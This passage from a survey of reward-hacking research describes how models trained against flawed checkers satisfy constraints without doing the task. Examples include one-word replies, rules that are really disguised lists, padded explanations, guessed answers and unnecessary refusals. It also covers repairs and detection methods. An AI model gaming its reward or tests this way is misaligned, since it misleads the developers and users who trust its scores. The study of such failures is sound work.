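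### Patches that held and patches that moved the exploit

Both teams eventually reached a version they were willing to use, so a series of patches can converge. The evidence for this is stronger for the crystals. An earlier version of the guarded reward kept single-element structures to between 2 and 15 per 1,000 in three runs with different random seeds. The team had also decided in advance to raise an alarm if any family of poorly referenced compounds exceeded 15 structures in the final test sample, and the largest family, compounds of bromine and caesium, reached 11. This is good evidence that 750 iterations of training did not produce a new exploit of the kind the team expected. Narayanan and colleagues give no such count for ether0, and the nitro groups show that its checks could still be exploited.

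The patches that moved the exploit elsewhere each left some region where the policy scored higher than its outputs warranted, and training moved the policy there. Capping the reward removed the extra credit for impossible energies but left poorly referenced hulls as the easiest place to get full reward. Abstention removed the credit there but also the risk of a penalty. The guard on single elements held because it gave them the lowest reward, which made that region worse than the alternatives.

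ether0's fragment check and the penalty for few competitors work on another principle. Neither names a particular exploit. Each requires evidence that the checker is on familiar ground and treats its absence as failure, so each can block exploits that nobody has seen yet. The penalty for few competitors removed nearly all the single-element crystals without mentioning them. The price is that the checker also rejects whatever is new and good, and novelty is the point of designing molecules and crystals. The general case for and against patching also rests on repairs in other fields, discussed later.

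None of these exploits lowered the score. People found them by looking at what the policy was making, where a chemist could easily spot the excess of magnesium. The public benchmark had the same gap as the reward, so it did not help. The team also ran twenty of the single-element packings through the evaluation program of MatterGen, another crystal generator, and the program accepted 16 as stable, unique and novel. A team that relied only on the benchmark's total would have seen the yield nearly triple to 37.6% and had no reason to add the last guard.

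## Language models that satisfy rule checkers and miss the task

A few lines of code can check whether a text contains exactly five numbers, uses only capital letters or ends with a certain phrase. Developers use such rules to test language models and to reward them in training. Unlike object detectors or learned energy models, these rules rarely give wrong results for what they measure, but they measure very little of what makes a reply useful. Researchers have found released models whose replies pass such checks without doing the task, and some have run training experiments to test whether the checks cause this.

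### Replies that meet the constraint and ignore the request

Users often add a constraint to a request, for example that a tiramisu recipe must not use any word twice. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 300 requests with such constraints. A program scores each reply on whether it meets the constraints, regardless of whether it answers the request. Even so, the testing firm Artificial Analysis and several model developers use this score alone to report how well models follow instructions.

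Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, also measured how well each reply answered the request, by averaging ratings from 1 to 10 given by three language models. For one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantial explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which received full marks on the benchmark but scored 2.00 for quality.

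Constraints can make good answers harder to write, so not every drop in quality is an exploit. For example, nobody can write a normal recipe without repeating a word. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint, but milder conflicts remain. The judges also rated each reply against the request alone, so a reply could lose points for an oddity that the constraint required. Neither point explains the five-number reply, because an explanation can easily contain five numbers.

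All the leading models that Yoon and colleagues compared answered well without constraints. When constraints were added, answer quality fell most in the models that satisfied the most constraints.

### Training on the constraint alone

Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to train Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and rewarded it only for meeting constraints. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges general replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one case, the prompt asked for the most profitable price for a pot of flowers and required certain keywords. The reply repeated the keywords many times without answering the question.

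Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tülu 3 and two smaller Qwen3 models, training each Qwen3 model both with and without written reasoning. The reward was the fraction of constraints that a reply met. Training raised the average share of IFBench prompts on which the models met the constraints from 26.98% to 44.93%, but average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five comparisons of a model before and after training.

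Meeting more constraints may explain some of the fall, but not all of it. On prompts where a model had already met the constraints before training, quality still dropped by 1.26 points. One such prompt asked for an explanation of a short Python function and allowed no word to appear more than five times. Before training, the model gave a clear explanation that obeyed the rule and scored 7, but after training its whole reply was "config", which scored 1.

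Both replies earn the full reward, but training moved to the short one because it earns more on average over many attempts. A one-word reply never breaks the rule, whereas a proper explanation breaks it whenever a common word such as "the" appears a sixth time. Consistent with this, the team found that quality and length fell most for constraints on words. The smallest model's average reply shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

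Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of models from OLMo 3, a released family whose developers have published their training methods. Each pair consisted of a model saved before the reinforcement learning stage and one saved after it. In every pair, the later model met more constraints but gave worse answers. That stage also included other kinds of task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint reward, but the result matches that of the controlled runs.

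Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) independently report in *LIFT* that training on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints often leads to reward hacking. In *LIFT*'s own training tasks, the model writes a document with constraints on each section. Most of the reward is for content, such as describing the first official tournament in a section on a championship's history, so a document with perfect formatting and no content gets almost no reward. The team found training on these tasks much less prone to reward hacking.

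However, a language model has to check the content, and its judgments agreed only moderately with people's, with an F1 score of 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement). Yoon and colleagues' quality ratings also come from language models, and they report no human ratings. The rating instructions ask for depth and creativity, which may count against a short but adequate reply. The problem with "config" is obvious without a judge, but small differences in quality deserve some caution.

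### Rewarding replies in a band of likelihood

Yoon and colleagues' repair starts from a rule of probability. For a request *x*, a constraint *c* and a reply *y*,

*P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the reply meets the constraint, which the checker tests. The second is how likely the reply would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. The checker does not measure this factor, so the policy loses no reward for answering "config", even though that is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

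The starting model can estimate the second factor, because it assigns a probability to every token. The team used the average log-probability of the reply's *n* tokens, given only the request and the earlier tokens:

ℓ(*y*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens)

An average of −1.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of 22%, and −5.9 to about 0.3%. The method then works as follows.

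1. Before training, the starting model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone.
2. A program computes ℓ for both replies, in each case given only the request. The value for the constrained reply is the lower limit of a band, and the value for the unconstrained reply is the upper limit.
3. During training, a reply below the band earns the ordinary checker reward.
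4. A reply inside the band earns an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
5. A reply above the band earns zero, even if it meets every constraint.

Suppose the limits are −1.8 and −1.1, and three replies each meet the prompt's only constraint. If their averages are −5.0, −1.4 and −0.6, they earn 1, 1.1 and 0, respectively. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, no reply gets the bonus.

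Quality held up even with a bonus of only 0.001. This may be because GRPO's rescaling can magnify small differences within a group, as rescaling did with Rangapur and colleagues' formatting penalty.

With the band, the five models met the constraints on 34.64% of prompts on average, and their quality score was 4.59, slightly higher than before training. They also beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks with more varied requirements. Models trained on the checker alone did so in only 14.

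The band is there because the simpler idea of rewarding likelihood directly failed. The table shows results for the smallest model.

| Training reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker alone | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker plus likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Band without lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
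| Band without upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Full band | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The team had added a second checker, which scored likelihood, to stop one exploit. When higher likelihood always earned more reward, the policy exploited this checker too by writing long, repetitive replies. A language model can predict a phrase almost perfectly once it has appeared several times, so repetition raises the average likelihood. Only 18% of neighbouring token pairs in these replies were distinct, compared with 71% before training. The upper limit on likelihood removes the reward for repetition because a natural answer to the request is only moderately predictable.

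The repair reduced the average gain in constraints met across the five models from 18 percentage points to 7.7. Some of the lost gain had come from empty replies such as "config", but the share can't be determined from the averages. A stronger KL penalty reduced the gain further. At the setting that kept the smallest model's quality at 3.98, the model met the constraints on 23.00% of prompts, hardly more than before training. A well-chosen penalty worked better in Liu and colleagues' image runs, perhaps because a small language model rarely meets a difficult word constraint and writes a good answer at the same time.

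### Asking whether the reply does what the user wanted

A language model can also judge quality during training, which Pyatkin and colleagues tried with a learned reward model. A reply that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 if not. With this change, Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score fell to 31.6, compared with 21.3 without it, but its IFBench score reached only 30, compared with 44.6.

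In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) use a check called IntentCheck, in which a language model is given the instruction without its programmatic constraints and judges whether the reply fulfils it. A reply earns 1 if it passes IntentCheck and every other check, and 0 otherwise. So "config" would earn nothing unless the judge made a mistake, whereas it would still earn the ordinary checker reward under Yoon and colleagues' method.

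The team also built a separate test for exploits using *trip wires*, which are instructions designed to elicit a known shortcut. One requires a blog title in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as an example. A program then checks whether the reply copied the example instead of inventing a title. Other trip wires detect dummy list entries, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. The results never enter the reward, so training does not directly reward the model for avoiding detection.

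In a run without IntentCheck, one prompt asked whether a restaurant review was positive or negative. It required capital letters, at least two passages in italics and fewer than three uses of the letter y. The model replied "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with three passages in italics. This met all three rules but didn't answer the question.

IntentCheck reduced the share of trip wires that caught an exploit from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run that used only rules written as code, the share reached 65.74%. A KL penalty did not prevent high rates here either. Yet a model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, an older benchmark of checkable constraints, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the model performed well.

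Trip wires detect only shortcuts that somebody thought of in advance, so part of a fall in the rate could come from the policy moving to other shortcuts. Two further results make this less likely but don't rule it out. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full system also improved on FollowBench, a benchmark with more open-ended constraints, from 52.01% to 56.08%, and its average over 12 tests of general ability stayed about the same.

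IntentCheck also needs a capable judge. The main runs used one with 32 billion parameters, which ran on eight additional processors. A judge with 7 billion parameters still reduced exploits considerably, but the general ability score of the 7-billion-parameter model being trained then fell from 66.95 to 64.70. Yoon and colleagues' band needs no judge because it reuses the starting model, which a KL penalty requires anyway.

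### Lists in place of rules

In the constraint tasks, the reward did not depend on the request at all. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a checker that tests the task, but not thoroughly enough. A model sees descriptions of several trains, some going east and some west, and must find a general rule that explains which go east.

The smallest example has two trains. Train0 has a red car, car0, and goes east. Train1 has a blue car, car1, and goes west. A good answer is the rule that a train goes east if it has a red car. Many correct rules are possible and each can be written in many ways, so the checker applies the answer to the trains and checks that each gets the right direction, rather than comparing the answer with a reference.

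A model can therefore pass without finding a rule, by answering that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. These answers are useless for any new train, and the instructions call for a rule that captures the underlying pattern.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars, for example from train0 to t1 and from car0 to c1, and change nothing else. They then apply the model's original answer to the renamed trains.

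| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| Train0 goes east and train1 goes west | Passes | Fails |
| A train goes east if it has car0 | Passes | Fails |

The last answer is a list written in the form of a rule. GPT-5 produced a longer version, in which a train goes east if it has any one of several named cars. GPT-5 mini openly listed ten trains. Helff and colleagues find the disguised list more worrying because a person could mistake it for a real rule, and they suggest that training may have encouraged concealment. A single answer cannot establish that, because the model may have been following the required format.

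The renaming test needs only one finished answer, so it works on models whose inner workings are secret. The team gave each model 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty and counted the answers that passed with the original names but failed with the new ones.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Real rules found, hardest quarter | Lists, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 84 |
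| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |

Eight other models, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Ministral 3, produced no lists. None had RLVR training, as far as the team could tell.

Lists were much more common on hard tasks, with 40 in the easier half of the levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5 nano produced about three quarters of the lists, but the pattern remains without it, with 4 in the easier half and 128 in the harder half. The paper's detailed counts differ from some of its totals by one.

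With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more lists, but it also found more real rules. At high effort, in the hardest quarter of the tasks, it found a rule in about 110 of 250 and gave a list in 59. Helff and colleagues suggest that models spend some of the extra computation on finding exploits. The counts also fit another explanation, that a model with more time writes a list when it fails to find a rule, where it would otherwise have given a wrong rule.

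### The same model trained with two checkers

The released models provide only weak evidence that RLVR causes the lists. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5, and the models differ in many other ways. The two OLMo 3 models had RLVR training and produced no lists. OLMo 3.1 had more of the same training and produced 13 lists. This is consistent with optimisation pressure causing them, but 13 is a small number and comes from one comparison.

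Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. One copy's reward came from the checker with the original names, and the other's from the checker with new names. The team recorded both checkers' scores in both runs, on a scale up to 10.

In the run with the original names, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score with new names levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed close to zero. Since the runs differed only in the checker, this is much better evidence of a cause than the comparison of released models. But the experiment had only one run per checker, and it used one fairly small model and one kind of puzzle.

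The score with new names is close to the exactly known true score that the controlled experiments in the next section have by design, but it can miss one exploit. Renaming leaves colours and other features unchanged, so a list that identified each train by its features would still pass. For example, "A train goes east if it has a short red car, or a long blue car with two wheels, or …" could cover every eastbound train without capturing any pattern. Testing the answer on trains that the model has not seen would catch many such lists. Helff and colleagues' runs show no sign of this exploit, but comparing their two scores would not reveal it.

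### Right answers without a derivation

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry that a program or model marks by the final answer alone. They use the term "solution hacking" for a correct answer found by search, guessing or memory when the question was meant to test a derivation.

One question asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory the question was meant to test.

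Whether the search is an exploit depends on the intended outcome. A number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes that multiply to the right number must be the correct answer, and someone who wanted the factors got them. Only an examiner who wanted evidence of a particular skill has reason to object, and the standard prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without ruling out a search. In the train tasks, by contrast, the prompt asked for a rule, and the list was useless without one.

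One physics question asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, to test whether the model can derive it from the law of elasticity. One model got stuck, wrote "I've seen this", and gave the parabola it remembered with a two-line justification. In a chemistry question about an unknown thallium salt, a model recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it contains the stated 81% metal by mass. It didn't rule out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%) by calculating their metal content. Both answers are right, but neither solution gives a reader enough reason to believe its answer, and answering from memory with so little checking would produce confident wrong answers to other questions.

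A panel of language models looked for such solutions and flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. Among answers marked correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven models.

The panel's errors make these figures uncertain. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The panel missed 39% of the solutions that experts called hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of those they called sound. Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel misses more than it wrongly flags. At these error rates, however, the panel would report too few hacks only where the true rate is above about 30%, and too many where it is lower. The error rates may not apply everywhere,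 because the team deliberately picked many suspicious solutions for the experts and the panel flagged very little on easy problems. A low figure such as Gemini's could therefore be too high or too low.

The team also told three models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest wording, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were correct and, according to the panel, properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from flagged solutions, though the instruction also stopped the models from answering some questions they could have solved properly.

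Ren and colleagues suspect that RLVR teaches this habit, because a reward for the final answer makes guessing more rewarding than giving up. They ran no training experiment to test this conjecture, and their results do not clearly support it. The rate of hacks fell with each new version in the GPT family, from 49.5% to 37.0%, and in the Gemini family, from 20.7% to 13.4%. In the Claude Opus family, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions and then rose to 35.2% in the next. Successive versions differ in much more than their amount of RLVR, so these trends do not refute the conjecture either.

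## Controlled experiments that record the true score alongside the reward

When the reward rises and the outputs get worse, researchers can rarely tell from that run alone how much damage the checker did. The task may have been too hard, or the training settings poor. Some researchers therefore train a policy on a checker with a flaw they introduced themselves, and score every output by a better standard that isn't used in the reward. As a control, they train a second copy of the policy on a sound checker.

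A control run with a sound checker is necessary because a flawed checker can do harm even while the true score rises. If the true score starts at 0.70 and reaches 0.75 with the flawed checker but 0.90 with the sound one, the flaw lowered the final true score by 0.15, even though the first run looks like a modest success on its own.

A gap between reward and true score can also exist without hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one language model's grades as the reward and a stronger model's grades as the standard, and compares the two every 20 training steps. If the first model just grades more leniently, its grades are higher by a constant amount from the start, so the paper treats only a widening gap as a sign of hacking.

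### Explanations whose true reasons a program can compute

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, by Arunkumar V and colleagues, has an unusually exact standard for the true score. The team trained a language model to explain the decisions of access-control software, which allows or blocks requests such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. The software goes through a list of rules in order and applies the first one that matches the request. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a computer to work out the decision for every combination.

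The computer can then work out the reasons as well. Suppose the software blocks a request, and three of its features guarantee that decision whatever the other seven are. If no two of them would be enough, the three form a minimal reason. Some requests have several minimal reasons, and a program finds them all by trying the 1,024 possible sets of features. The true score of an explanation is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

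where *P* is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and *R* is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. Explanations lose points if they are too long or state the wrong decision.

Late in one run, the model explained why the software had blocked an intern's email. It cited eight features, including the intern's role, the missing authentication, the public destination and two earlier violations. Only three affected the decision. *P* was therefore 3/8 and *R* was 1, which gives a true score of 0.55.

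The checker in that run tested only whether the cited features guaranteed the decision. They did, so the explanation scored 1.00. An explanation that cited just the three relevant features would also have scored 1.00, and its true score would have been the same. If the three form a single reason, an explanation that cited two of them would have a true score of 0.80, but the checker would have scored it below the padded explanation because two features don't guarantee the decision. A policy that can't reliably identify the relevant features therefore gets the highest reward by citing as many features as it can.

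### An audit before training

Before training anything, the team ran most of their seven kinds of flawed checker on ready-made explanations of 60 requests. Some explanations were accurate, and others were incomplete, padded with every feature, or plainly wrong. For each checker, the team measured the selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and the average difference between its score and the true score. A checker is optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low.

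A checker that tested only whether the explanation stated the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because both good and bad explanations state the right decision. The sufficiency checker's selection error was 0.208.

The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps on each checker. They had already fine-tuned it on example explanations, and it started with a true score of 0.731. They tested each trained model on 96 requests, under lists of rules not seen in training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

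| Checker that gave the reward | Selection error | True score after training | Steps without a learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score (control) | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model picks out the cited features | not in this audit | 0.865 | 26 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
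| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Right decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| *R* only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

### Four ways for a run to turn out

The sufficiency checker led to padding. In the first run, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the checker reported 0.940. The two controls averaged 0.871, so the flaw lowered the final true score by about 0.20, mostly by preventing improvement. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, as the team had predicted. The explanations also got slightly shorter, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the padding. The checker that measured only *R*, which also has no penalty for extra features, led to padding too,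 and reported 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

Learning mostly stopped with the checker that scored only the decision. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so in 137 of 150 steps all the explanations in the group had the same score and every advantage was zero.

Random misreading diluted the signal. With ten features per explanation, misreading 15% of features affects about 80% of explanations. The team contrasts this dilution with hacking, but at 15% it lowered the true score by 0.19 and 0.22, about as much as padding did. A developer could have noticed this problem, unlike padding, because the noisy checker gave the finished explanations low scores, about 0.15 below their true scores. One explanation from the 30% run cited two different rules and said that the system allows such sharing by default, while explaining why the system had blocked it. Its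 true score was still 0.60, because the exact score depends mainly on which features a text names and ignores most contradictions.

The remaining errors did little or no harm. A checker that lacked one of the rules scored explanations more than 0.3 too low by the end, but the policies trained on it did as well as the controls. The training algorithm compares outputs within a group, so only the ranking and spacing of their scores matter, and this checker still ranked most pairs correctly. Likewise, an optimistic checker that adds 0.2 to every score changes no advantage. Optimism is dangerous when it favours particular bad outputs that the policy can produce.

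The team combined these observations in a formula for the true score lost relative to the control:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the measured loss was 0.20. The selection error of 0.209 comes from a repeat of the audit on the training rules, which also measured an error of 0.090 for the language model judge. The third factor is needed because selection error counts a tie as half a mistake, although a tie has no effect on the policy, while a reversed ranking moves it in the wrong direction. The formula did worse for the decision-only checker, predicting a loss of 0.07 when the measured loss was 0.16. The team fitted the formula to 13 finished runs, so testing it would require new runs.

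### What a second implementation confirmed

The team rewrote the training program and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, with different model families, starting points and numerical precision. They wrote down their predictions before each set of runs.

Training on the sufficiency checker again lowered the true score in all ten new runs, and in seven of them the loss was more than twice its standard error. The policies again cited more features than their controls, and the checker overstated their true scores by 0.14 to 0.24, compared with an average of 0.31 in the original runs. The checker that confused related features and the one that lacked a rule again did little harm.

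The effect was smaller in the repeat runs, where losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs. For the first repeat, the formula predicted a loss of 0.31, but the team measured 0.08. In tests, neither the number of trainable parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference. For the same selection error, optimistic errors still did 3.2 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, but the uncertainty range is 1.0 to 10.5. A developer can therefore use the audit to rank checkers by risk, but not to predict how large a loss a particular checker will cause.

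One successful prediction concerned the policy's ability. Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, lost almost nothing (0.02) when it started from brief fine-tuning, but lost 0.09 after longer fine-tuning. A policy may need some competence before it can exploit a checker, in which case tests on weak models would understate the problem. The team trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit in memory.

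The padding also persisted on real rules. The team translated 14 published access-control policies into their format and tested the trained models on five of them. The padding model covered 96.5% of the reasons, and its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of six models, though the differences were within the margin of error. Some of these policies have only three features, so citing nearly all of them lowers precision only slightly, and even an exact score can fail to reveal the padding.

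### Refusals and generic answers to questions about pictures

Most tasks have no true score that can be computed, so researchers use a stronger model's judgment as the standard instead. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer questions about pictures. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, judged whether each answer was a hack, such as an unnecessary refusal or a generic reply that ignored the picture.

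The first reward depended mainly on whether the reply contained a phrase such as "I cannot".

| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A model that can tell risky questions from harmless ones earns an average of about 2.0 under these rules. A model that can't tell them apart earns more on average by refusing whenever the chance that a question is risky exceeds one third. The main training set had 415 harmless questions and 234 risky ones, so refusing everything earned an average of +0.12 and answering everything earned −0.12.

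The rules also favoured empty answers. Any reply without a refusal phrase counted as answering, and each word reduced the reward by 0.01. Ten generic words in reply to a harmless question would earn a reward of 1.50, while a helpful answer of 100 words would earn 0.60.

The second reward added points for using the words of a reference answer. The third also gave points for naming things in the picture, which a program checked against a prepared list of keywords. The table shows the share of post-training answers that the judge classified as hacks.

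| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or answer only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus words of a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus keywords from the picture | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, perhaps because they could better tell which questions were risky, but training on the first reward still made many of the largest model's answers worse. When the judge compared each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning, it rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers as worse after training on the first reward, and 26.4% as worse after training on the second.

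The second reward's advantage may be partly due to the evaluation method, because the judge received the same reference answer that the reward used. A policy trained to resemble that answer was therefore likely to score well with the judge. Yao and colleagues did not use large-scale human ratings, and they warn that their rates may reflect the judge's biases.

Adding ambiguous questions raised the hacking rate, from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model under the first reward. Yao and colleagues attribute such increases to flaws in the reward at the boundary between safe and unsafe. The first reward has such a flaw because, with the ambiguous questions included, refusing everything earned an average of 0.72 and answering everything earned nothing. The second reward removed this incentive by making refusal of ambiguous questions worth less than an answer, but the rate rose by almost as much,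 from 25.5% to 30.6%. The test set also gained ambiguous questions, so a harder test may explain part of both increases.

### Keywords or a model as evidence of looking

The keyword check was meant to make the models look at the picture, but hacking was more common with the check than without it at all four model sizes. Naming listed objects earned points whether or not the answer made sense. The check also deducted points for words that appeared in neither the reference answer nor the keyword list, so a correct description in other words could lose more points than a string of copied keywords. The increases in hacking were small, between 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points, or seven to eleven answers in a test of 320 questions. Any one increase could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for four increases.

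In a separate experiment on charts, the 235-billion-parameter model replaced the keyword check and assessed whether each answer reflected the picture. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only when the checker of that evidence is reliable. That is plausible, but their comparison changes the task as well as the checker. The same model also checked the evidence in training and labelled the hacks afterwards, so the measure of hacking was no longer independent of the reward, and the policy may have learned to produce answers that this particular model accepts.

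The training algorithm also affected the hacking rate. In a stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal sentence and less for everything else. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. This is some evidence that GRPO's division by the standard deviation limits the effect of an extreme reward.

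### A video model that ignores the order of events

A standard can also test whether an answer depends on the right information. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos, rewarding correct answers. The test had 640 five-option questions about the order of actions or events. Xu asked each question twice, once with the original video and once with its frames in random order. A model that relies on the order should often change its answer when the frames are shuffled.

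Early in training, 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same. Between about steps 16 and 24, this share jumped to 91%, and a second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve. Xu interprets the jump as the model ceasing to use the video and starting to answer from general expectations. Part of the jump could be harmless, because a model may be able to infer the last event from a single frame. The share was already high before training, so the test questions probably depended less on order than intended.

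Xu then added a penalty of strength λ for every correct answer that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled.

| λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Correct answers | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the percentage of answers that were both correct and dependent on the order of the frames. These rose from 4% of the total to 14% and then 17%, so the penalty did some good, but it also removed far more correct answers than it added of this kind.

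Xu suggests that accuracy fell because the shortcut had been inflating it, but the reward formula allows another explanation. A correct answer earned 0.9 and the required format earned 0.1. With λ at 1, a correct answer that the policy still gave after shuffling earned nothing in total, while a wrong answer in the right format still earned 0.1. The policy could therefore gain by giving wrong answers to questions it could answer from a single frame. The shuffling test had also become part of the reward, so it was no longer independent evidence.

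The timing of the penalty also mattered. Xu applied it for 50 steps to versions of the model saved at different points. Starting the penalty before the jump brought the share of unchanged answers down to 60%, while starting it well after the jump left the share between 78% and 88%. These runs all used the same model and the same kind of penalty.

### Why random errors can be tolerable

These results seem to conflict with the title of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). The team trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems, where the supplied tests give a nearly error-free standard. They deliberately corrupted the reward. With a set probability, they swapped passes and failures in the test results of every program in a group.

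Reversing 20% of groups kept the average score within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. The true losses could be larger, since the test had only 90 problems and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

Reversing every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. When 20% of groups are reversed, the wrong updates cancel part of the right ones and leave 60% of the original signal. Learning slows but keeps its direction, as the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts for random errors.

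Errors in individual results do more harm than errors that reverse a whole group. When the team reversed the results of single programs with a probability of only 10%, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. One likely reason is that the model normally learns nothing from a group in which every program fails. Reversing the whole group keeps its scores equal, so the model still learns nothing, but reversing one result rewards a bad program at random.

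Tolerance for reward errors also varied with the model and the training recipe. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In the access-control experiments, when the checker misread 15% of features, the true score fell to 0.083 under an earlier training recipe with larger, uncapped updates, compared with 0.678 under the final recipe. One control run with exact rewards also collapsed under the earlier recipe, so noise and unstable training made each other worse.

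### Errors that a policy can learn

A checker's score can be written as a sum, as in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

score = true quality + bias + random noise

Noise in a judge's scores tends to cancel out over many outputs, but a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a bias. Gupta and Joshi report that when they planted eight biases in a judge, policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

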